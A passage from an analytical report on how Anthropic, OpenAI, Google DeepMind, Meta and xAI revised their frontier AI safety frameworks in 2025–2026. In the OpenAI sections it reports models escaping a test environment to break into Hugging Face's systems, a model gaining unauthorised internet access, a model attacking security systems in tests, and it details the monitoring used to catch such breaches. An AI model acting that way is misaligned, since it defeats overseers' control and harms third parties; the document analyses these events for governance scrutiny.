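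Unclear thresholds are a good reason to stop relying on fixed tests but a poor reason to give up the pause, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can treat it as if it were. Anthropic did this with ASL-3. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends on a forecast about competition and on the lack of help from governments.

Shortly before joining Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky had already made a broader case for revising such policies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, he argued, but companies need some way of managing the risk now, and strict rules written too early could be badly designed. He proposed that companies treat safety rules as they treat software, by releasing an early version, trying it, noticing what goes wrong and improving it.

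On this view, an early commitment is "a sort of minimum viable product", a first version just good enough to learn from. It will often be vague and poorly justified, unlike the risk assessments at a nuclear plant. Karnofsky thought critics would do better to look at how often companies revised their rules and whether they listed the important open questions and eventually answered them. He wanted policymakers to encourage revision rather than impose detailed rules or wait for the subject to mature.

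Anthropic revises often, so it does well on the first of those tests. Its record on the second is mixed. It said in 2023 that it hadn't worked out ASL-4, and in 2026 that it might not be able to build such safeguards alone. That is an answer, but people who expected the safeguards have reason to be disappointed. The comparison with software is also imperfect, because a customer who dislikes a new version can usually stop using it, while people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe can't opt out of a company's revised safety rules.

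### When does stopping alone help?

Anthropic's argument about competitors can be tested with invented numbers. Suppose a developer's work adds 4 points to the world's risk of catastrophe and its rivals' work adds 10. If the developer pauses, its own contribution falls to 1, because people still use its existing models. If the rivals carry on as before, total risk falls from 14 to 11.

But the rivals may gain customers and hire staff, and use both to build faster. Pausing lowers total risk only if this raises the rivals' risk by less than 3 points. If it adds 2, the total is 13 and the pause has helped, but if it adds 5, the total is 16 and the pause has done harm.

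The likelihood of a rise of 3 depends on how much of the developer's work rivals take over and how carefully they do it. If they took over half, which would have carried 1.5 points of risk with the developer, they would have to do it twice as dangerously to cancel the benefit. If they took over all of it, being slightly less careful than the developer would be enough to raise the total risk. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger if rivals would quickly take over the work and are much less careful. Anthropic didn't estimate either when it published version 3.0.

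Anthropic also said that responsible developers who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research. If that research had been reducing the rivals' risk by 1 point, losing it would cancel a third of the benefit of pausing. However, a developer that stops training larger models can keep studying its existing ones, at least for a while.

A pause might also make rivals more careful, either because they feel less hurried or because a government takes notice when a leading company halts its own business. If the rivals' risk fell by 1 point, the total would drop to 10. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would cause some alarm, and it reported little effect. But it crossed into ASL-3 without stopping, so its experience is weak evidence of how rivals or governments would respond to a real pause.

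If every developer accepts this argument, none will pause, even when pausing together would lower the total risk. Suppose there are two developers, each adding 4 points of risk. If only one pauses, its own risk falls to 1 but the other's rises to 7.5. The total goes from 8 to 8.5, so each is right to carry on. If both paused, the total would be 2. This is a good reason to want a law, or a promise from each to stop if the other stops. Anthropic's second condition on competitors is something like that promise, but if each developer waits for strong evidence that the other is already careful, neither will go first.

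### Had Anthropic promised too much?

Critics object both to the withdrawal of the old promise and to how Anthropic had presented it. Tech Trenches compares the promise to a brake and calls it the only commitment in the 2023 policy that really bound the company. Version 3.0 supports this reading, because Anthropic wrote there that the previous policy had committed it to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers did the same.

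People may have made choices because of the promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they joined. He doesn't say how many came because of the promise to pause, but it was among the best-known parts of Anthropic's approach to safety, and someone who turned down another job for it can't easily undo that decision. As in any commitment problem, Anthropic had already received much of the benefit of the promise by the time it dropped it.

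Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. The 2023 edition let the board amend it after consulting the Trust, and allowed much looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic went further and said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without adequate safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's contribution to the danger would then be small. The policy therefore already had a competitor clause sixteen months before version 3.0, and Anthropic later described the old promise as stronger than it was.

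This reply shows that Anthropic was allowed to change the policy, but it is weaker evidence that readers should have expected this change. In 2023 the company predicted that most updates would be incremental, such as adding a new safety level or adjusting a test, but it called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite. Readers could also easily miss the narrow exceptions to the broad, prominent main promise. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so employees and others who relied on the old promise had no time to object or make other plans.

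Tech Trenches also points to money. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, twelve days after closing a $30 billion investment round. The blog is right not to claim that the money led Anthropic to drop the promise. The company's value had been climbing steeply for years, so almost any later change to the policy would have come at a higher valuation.

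Anthropic's test results are better evidence about the timing. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Reaching that threshold wouldn't by itself have forced a pause, since the main extra requirement was a written case about the risk of misbehaviour, and Anthropic had started publishing similar reports voluntarily. But Anthropic was getting close to the levels it had never defined. The timing is equally consistent with its stated wish to change the rules before reaching those levels and with an attempt to avoid a rule that was about to constrain it.

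### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Nine months later Anthropic reached the research threshold, at least by its own forecast. By then the policy defined the threshold mainly as AI progress moving twice as fast as it otherwise would. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and further acceleration must seem likely. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes this or expects it.

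In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to settle the question, which illustrates the ambiguity Anthropic had complained about in February.

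On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It thought its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but it wasn't certain. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much faster it expected progress to become. The company was still "evaluating the implications". A few days earlier, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

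Using a forecast was the more cautious choice because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier filing that it once recognized an acceleration only afterwards. Under version 2.1, a dramatic acceleration of research called for particular safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without them. But under the new rules, it calls for the logging, research and reports that Anthropic had planned, and training can continue before any of these are complete.

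The first condition on competitors would probably not have required a delay either. It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, and Amodei thinks leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The delay

Even so, on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the start moved from November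 to January, and Amodei said it would move again if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by then.

Anthropic seems to have used the time for real safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The old promise would have made preparations like these a condition of training.

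The delay is more limited than a full pause. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also kept releasing products, including Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Outsiders can't check the dates either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the same critical blog, Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. It still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company had told investors on 26 October that it had recently delayed a new model by more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. The filing is fairly good evidence of a delay, but it also means that Anthropic chose the delay before it declared the research threshold met.

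Amodei also announced a second measure, which he called experimental. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. He described this as a small first step towards preventing AI from building ever better versions of itself without human guidance. The rule exempts safety and security research, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. That could be hard to decide, because a better way of finding a model's mistakes may make the model both safer and more useful.

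Anthropic arguably never needed the old promise, since it slowed down without one. The delay also hurt its competitive position if Amodei is right that six weeks is very substantial in such a close race, although the company's shares rose on the day he announced it. The company had said plainly in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should.

But a promise to pause matters most when executives would rather carry on. Anthropic's executives wanted the November delay, so it can't show how they would act if they didn't want to pause. They also made the decision in comfortable circumstances, around the time of a share sale that raised $81 billion. A company that had just fallen behind a rival would find the same delay much harder to accept.

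Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and partly because he believes Anthropic can build it safely. In what amounts to a new promise, he writes that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe otherwise. Under the 2023 policy, a test result combined with a missing safeguard was supposed to force a pause. Now the decision depends on executives changing their minds about their own work, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei expects them to notice a problem in time. Amodei partly concedes the point in his own essay, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

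The delay also suggests that Anthropic could have chosen a compromise in February, such as promising to wait up to three months for unfinished safeguards, whatever its rivals did. A short wait can pass the test that a long pause fails, because few customers will change supplier in six weeks. In the earlier example, a short wait might raise the rivals' risk by only 0.2 while lowering the developer's own by 1. Such a promise would have been much weaker than the original, but the company would have had to amend its policy in public to escape it.

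## Why has OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, rewrote it in April 2025, and promised in August 2026 to rewrite it again. The 2025 version loosened some limits and tightened others. In 2026 the company changed its conduct, apparently without changing the April 2025 text. It interpreted one rule narrowly, paused training several times and held back a model.

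### The two versions compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and "model autonomy", meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without people. Staff scored each model low, medium, high or critical for each risk, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI used the scores with safeguards to decide whether it could release the model or develop it further.

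| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Only at medium or lower, with safeguards in place | At High or above, only once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Further development | Only at high or lower, with safeguards in place | At Critical, none until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level |
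| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on stated conditions |
| Tests during training | Continual, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a chosen point, if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly | Given low priority, in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards |

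The release rule changed less than the table suggests. Even in 2023, OpenAI could release a dangerous model if safeguards brought its score down to medium, and it counted restricting access to trusted customers as a safeguard. The bigger change was in how staff decide whether safeguards work. They used to repeat the capability tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI now rightly calls that approach flawed, since a model that refuses a tester's questions would score low until somebody found a jailbreak. Staff now assess each safeguard separately, which should tell them more. But this method ends in a judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient, rather than a score that might embarrass a manager who wanted to release the model.

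OpenAI lowered the critical threshold for cybersecurity and raised it for biological weapons. To count as critical in cybersecurity, a model once had to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects without help. It now has to do so only in many well-protected critical systems. For biological weapons, a model was critical in 2023 if it could help anyone make a known weapon. The 2025 definition covers models that can help experts create highly dangerous new threats, or that can carry out the whole process themselves.

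OpenAI also raised the threshold for AI research. In 2023, it gave the example of a model that could independently find a way to double the efficiency of computing. To meet the 2025 threshold, a model has to be a superhuman research scientist or, for several months running, produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

The 2025 version also slightly reduces the board's role. In 2023, weeks after directors had dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, OpenAI promised to give them the relevant documents without being asked and to consult them on appointments to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version drops both promises, though a board committee can still demand reports and reverse decisions. These changes favour management, as the self-interest explanation predicts, but they are small.

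### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules on political uses of its products and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It reserved the framework for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, not possible with the tools available in about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda that swayed an election might do great harm without meeting these criteria.

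OpenAI moved the risks from nuclear weapons and from models that copy themselves to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It argued that building a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials and secret knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

Outside experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision to downgrade persuasion. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune in April 2025 that it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher whom Fortune did not name thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with persuasion, since developers struggle to test for it before release. They may both be right, because a risk can be serious and still suit a threshold poorly. But without a threshold, nothing in the framework stops OpenAI from releasing a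 dangerously persuasive model.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objected to a change that the company left out of its list of changes. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of a model that it had specially trained for a particular misuse. In 2025 it promised to test a version that hardly ever refuses requests, and mentioned special training only as something it might do before publishing a model's weights. This makes sense for judging the risk from ordinary customers, who can't retrain the model so freely, but less sense for judging the risk from a thief who has stolen the weights and can.

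OpenAI's general reasons were that a year of work had given it a clearer idea of how to rank risks, and that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. That may be true, but OpenAI needed to move quickly at least partly because of competition.

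### The competitor clause

The 2025 version lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the reduction.
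- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Suppose Heron's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts at serious misuse, and a careless rival's stop 40. The last condition alone would let Heron's developer go down to 45. This may add little harm if criminals can already get what they want easily from the rival's model, but it could add a lot if that model is less capable or harder to obtain. Heron's developer makes this judgment itself, and it gains customers or saves money if it decides the added harm is small.

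OpenAI included the last condition to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would partly work. If every developer had the same clause, none could use it to go below 40, but they could all end up close to 40.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. When it released Astra, it argued that its own safeguards were good enough and announced no reduction. But rivals can also influence its decisions about ordinary releases, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to tell the public how much this counted.

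### One rule, two readings

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics complained under California's new AI law that OpenAI had skipped a safeguard its own framework required.

The rule is in a table that lists each dangerous ability, the harm it could cause, and the required safeguards. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards include protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving the staff who use it. Autonomy doesn't appear in the safeguards column.

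The column on harm includes the risks that people could use the model to automate attacks and that the model might get round OpenAI's own controls. The second risk applies to a model that also has "a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning that it can carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The critics argued that the safeguards column should be read literally. OpenAI replied that the extra protections applied only to a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. Nolan (2026) recounts the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*.

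OpenAI's reading has some logic. A safeguard should address a danger, and the only danger in that row that comes from the model itself depends on autonomy. But people usually write a rule's conditions into the rule, as OpenAI did in this same line when it limited the protections to large-scale internal deployment.

Two other passages support the critics. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI listed among its possible responses a misalignment report for any model with a High or Critical ability, although "possible" leaves it some room not to produce one. In an appendix, it named "lack of autonomous capability" as one way to show that a model is adequately safe from misalignment. This suggests that the requirement applies whatever a model's level of autonomy, and that low autonomy is one way to meet it.

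The critics' reading puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which would have needed tests showing that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act on its own for long. On OpenAI's reading, it was enough that the model hadn't shown that it could.

OpenAI may have intended the condition from the start and drafted the table badly, in which case it was explaining the rule rather than reinterpreting it. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, but they can see that the company chose the less demanding of two readings when the rule first applied. It could easily have clarified the sentence afterwards, but it hadn't done so when the question came up again in July.

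### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan reports that the models worked independently for days, which looks very much like long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had been among the critics in February and now asked where the safeguards were.

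The incident exposes a weakness in OpenAI's reading of the framework. If protections begin only once a model has shown long-range autonomy, the developer has to notice the ability before it causes harm. The incident doesn't prove that Johnson was right in February, since it involved later models and GPT-5.3-Codex may have lacked the ability. OpenAI could also argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment".

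According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), before July the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its best models and on its most important training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its released products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to this test.

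Critics also asked whether these models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had said it would halt development. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it wasn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnson also thought a plain reading of the definition pointed to Critical, but admitted it was vague. The definition calls for exploits "of all severity levels", so OpenAI could insist on more serious exploits than the models had used.

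OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on this point. It has since said that it rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High, and that Astra is the first model it has rated Critical. It did not compare the July attack with its definition. If experts can't apply a threshold to a real attack, the company has a good deal of freedom in interpreting it.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was pausing all Astra work that fell short of new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of cyber risks.

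Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required a slowdown, but the framework may have required OpenAI to pause development entirely. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. The 2025 version specifies standards only for the High level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

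On 18 August, some Astra training and testing was continuing under the new controls, while many other workloads remained paused. OpenAI could argue that the requirement to halt didn't apply because it hadn't yet rated Astra Critical, or that it had specified the necessary standards when it wrote the new controls. The second argument is better because it would still have held after a Critical rating. A strict reader might answer that a company can't meet this condition by announcing controls as it goes along.

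OpenAI doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree that a safeguards standard is good enough for Critical capability, and it can specify the standard before anyone has built the controls. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, said its safeguards were sufficient for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ran a test, modelled on the July incident, of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its task was too hard. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

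These are large improvements on tests that OpenAI designed and ran. About one jailbreak request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI also relies on screening, monitoring and restricted access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find the safeguards sufficient. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity sales a vital source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. In November it released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, and planned to offer it within weeks to all approved customers in its tier for advanced security work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox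 that Mozilla classed as high severity. Defenders clearly benefit from such a model, but readers of the framework who expected a Critical rating to mean a long pause have seen two Critical models reach customers in about two months.

### The pauses and their costs

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then brought workloads back one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

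In a second incident, on 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access without permission. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November account.

OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That percentage varies a lot between workloads and does not refer to OpenAI's total computing power.

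That expense covers a system that examines a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

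These measures are the best evidence in OpenAI's record that it learns from experience. They followed a specific failure, addressed the gap that had allowed it, and slowed the company down in a close race. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says OpenAI told reporters that the measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach. Public pressure probably contributed too, since OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had carried on as before after its models broke into another company's systems.

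OpenAI then shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, having planned to release it in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released other models in the series, and published safety findings for one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

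The framework probably supported the same decision. One way OpenAI can argue that a model is safe from misalignment is to show that it consistently follows instructions, which would have been hard to show for GPT-6.1 Astra. But the leadership could have relied on another argument, such as close monitoring, and released the model. The decision is harder to explain by competition or a desire for revenue than any other the company made in 2026.

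### Did OpenAI dissolve its Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and divided the team's work among existing teams. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before its stock-market flotation. A spokesperson denied the report, saying "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson also said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts and notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

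Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Specialists may do better work inside the groups that build the safeguards. But a model that is good at both hacking and AI research could be more dangerous than either ability alone suggests, so somebody has to consider the two together. Perhaps Jain or the Safety Advisory Group does this.

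The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in 2023, gave the Preparedness team a list of duties, including a monthly report to the leadership and the board on all the tracked risks. OpenAI would have had to amend the framework to dissolve the team. The 2025 version does not list the team among those with responsibilities, so OpenAI can now reorganise or abolish the team without changing any rule.

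### Which of these steps are rules?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new framework it promised in August. It used the April 2025 definition when it rated Astra on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an updated Model Spec and several other documents dated between 7 October and 9 November, but no Preparedness Framework. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its practices but doesn't replace the framework.

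In that document OpenAI adopted safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next step, and acknowledged that they slow releases down. It also described a safety review before each stage of a model's life, and said the Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions. The framework already requires the group to review every covered release, so these reviews could add a check at earlier stages, where the July and September incidents happened. Their effect will depend largely on how often the group chooses to do them.

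Most of what OpenAI did in 2026 rests on decisions by its management:

| Step | Basis | How OpenAI could drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient safeguards before release | Preparedness Framework | Amend the framework, or accept weaker safeguards as sufficient |
| A halt at Critical until standards exist | Preparedness Framework | Amend the framework, or declare that the standards exist |
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools | Requirement announced in August 2026 | Change an internal requirement |
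| Safety cases and reviews before each stage | Account published in November 2026 | Change an internal procedure |
| Training pauses | Management decisions | Already over |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Management decision, probably in line with the framework | Decide to release it |

The rows that depend on the framework are only slightly more secure. OpenAI's leadership approves amendments, appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which has no power to delay. The only formal obstacle inside the company is that the board's committee can reverse leadership's decisions. Outsiders could easily notice an amendment if OpenAI published it, but they might never hear that the company had cut back its monitoring.

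OpenAI has a fair reason for not turning every practice into a rule. It was still changing its controls from month to month in the autumn of 2026, so a detailed rule written in August might have been out of date by November. But some rules don't need much detail. OpenAI could promise never to train or test its most capable models with tools unless monitors are running, and leave the design of the monitors to its engineers. It could then improve the monitors as often as it liked, but it would have to amend the framework before switching them off to save a fifth of the computing power.

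## Across the industry, do revisions loosen the rules or tighten them?

Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revisions strengthened some rules and weakened others. Google DeepMind's revisions have made its rules stricter overall, while Meta's revision is hard to classify. xAI set numerical limits in August 2025 and removed them ten months later. All five companies have changed their rules about what they may do much more readily than their rules about who decides.

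### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has revised its 2024 framework three times, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm if it had no added protections.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) dropped autonomy as a separate area and added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The September 2025 edition added the risk that a model resists being shut down, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). It also added "harmful manipulation", in which a model is persuasive enough to change people's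 beliefs. OpenAI had dropped its threshold for persuasion, a similar risk, five months earlier.

The April 2026 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced lower thresholds for models that could cause "significant" but not "severe" harm. It also raised the recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The new standard adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, such as through background checks and insider-risk teams. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had removed skilled insiders from the threats its own security standard covered.

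Google can accept weaker security than these recommendations call for if its measures "match or exceed" those protecting similar models elsewhere, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The first exception is a competitor clause. OpenAI also has one and promises to tell the public if it uses it, but Google makes no such promise. Google recommends much stronger security for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

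In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomed the April changes but found the governance section thin, because it doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The February 2025 framework named an AGI Safety Council, but Google now refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Google (2026) wrote in a separate report that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The framework doesn't name that forum, so the company could replace it without amending the framework.

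Google has since decided to move 90 risk assessors from DeepMind to Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian report that relays an account in Quartz. Their work includes testing whether models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Several assessors feared losing independence and access to DeepMind's developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said it would keep its access, computing power and staff numbers. The move might make the assessors more independent of the people who build the models, but their new division has its own interest in reassuring governments.

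### Meta

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) gave a blunt instruction for each level of risk. Meta softened those instructions in April 2026, when it published its second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
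| What makes a model High | It gives "significant uplift" towards an attack | It could "substantially contribute" to an attack |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta's revision changed the headings more than the rules. The old version allowed Meta to release a High-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and to resume work on a Critical-risk model once it had identified adequate protections. The new version requires Meta to put the protections in place and test them before it continues. However, the old version required Meta to pause and investigate first, and the new one doesn't clearly require a pause.

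Meta also widened the definition of Critical, which used to cover only models that would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, could cut the time a skilled gang needs to disable a hospital network from six months to two weeks. The gang could have disabled the network without Heron, so Heron wouldn't have been Critical under the old rule. Under the new one, it would be Critical if the danger arose during development, for example because someone could misuse an internal version.

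Another change makes it harder for Meta to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to rivals. Both versions of its rules cover only harms that people couldn't already cause with existing tools, but in 2026 Meta specified that those tools don't include general-purpose AI. A model can therefore count as dangerous even if another company's model offers the same help.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the company's new framework "more rigorous". That description fits the wider list of risks and the new duty to publish a safety report with each frontier release, but it fits the rules on stopping less well. The revision looks looser if you compare only the headings and stricter if you compare only the definitions, so it is best described as mixed.

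### xAI

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, published its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*. The draft covered only models that xAI hadn't started developing, and it listed tests of dangerous knowledge with "X%" where the limits should be. xAI promised a new version within three months but took six to publish it.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, applied to existing models and contained two real limits. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public test that compares a model's ordinary answers with its answers under pressure to lie. The second limit was very weak, since a model that lied 49 times out of 100 would pass.

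The August edition also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement. In the draft six months earlier, xAI said it "would immediately notify" them if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In August, it said it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted.

In December 2025, two days before California's AI law took effect, xAI revised the framework again to comply with it. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both numbers and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI had previously focused on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law's definition uses the same $1 billion figure but also covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

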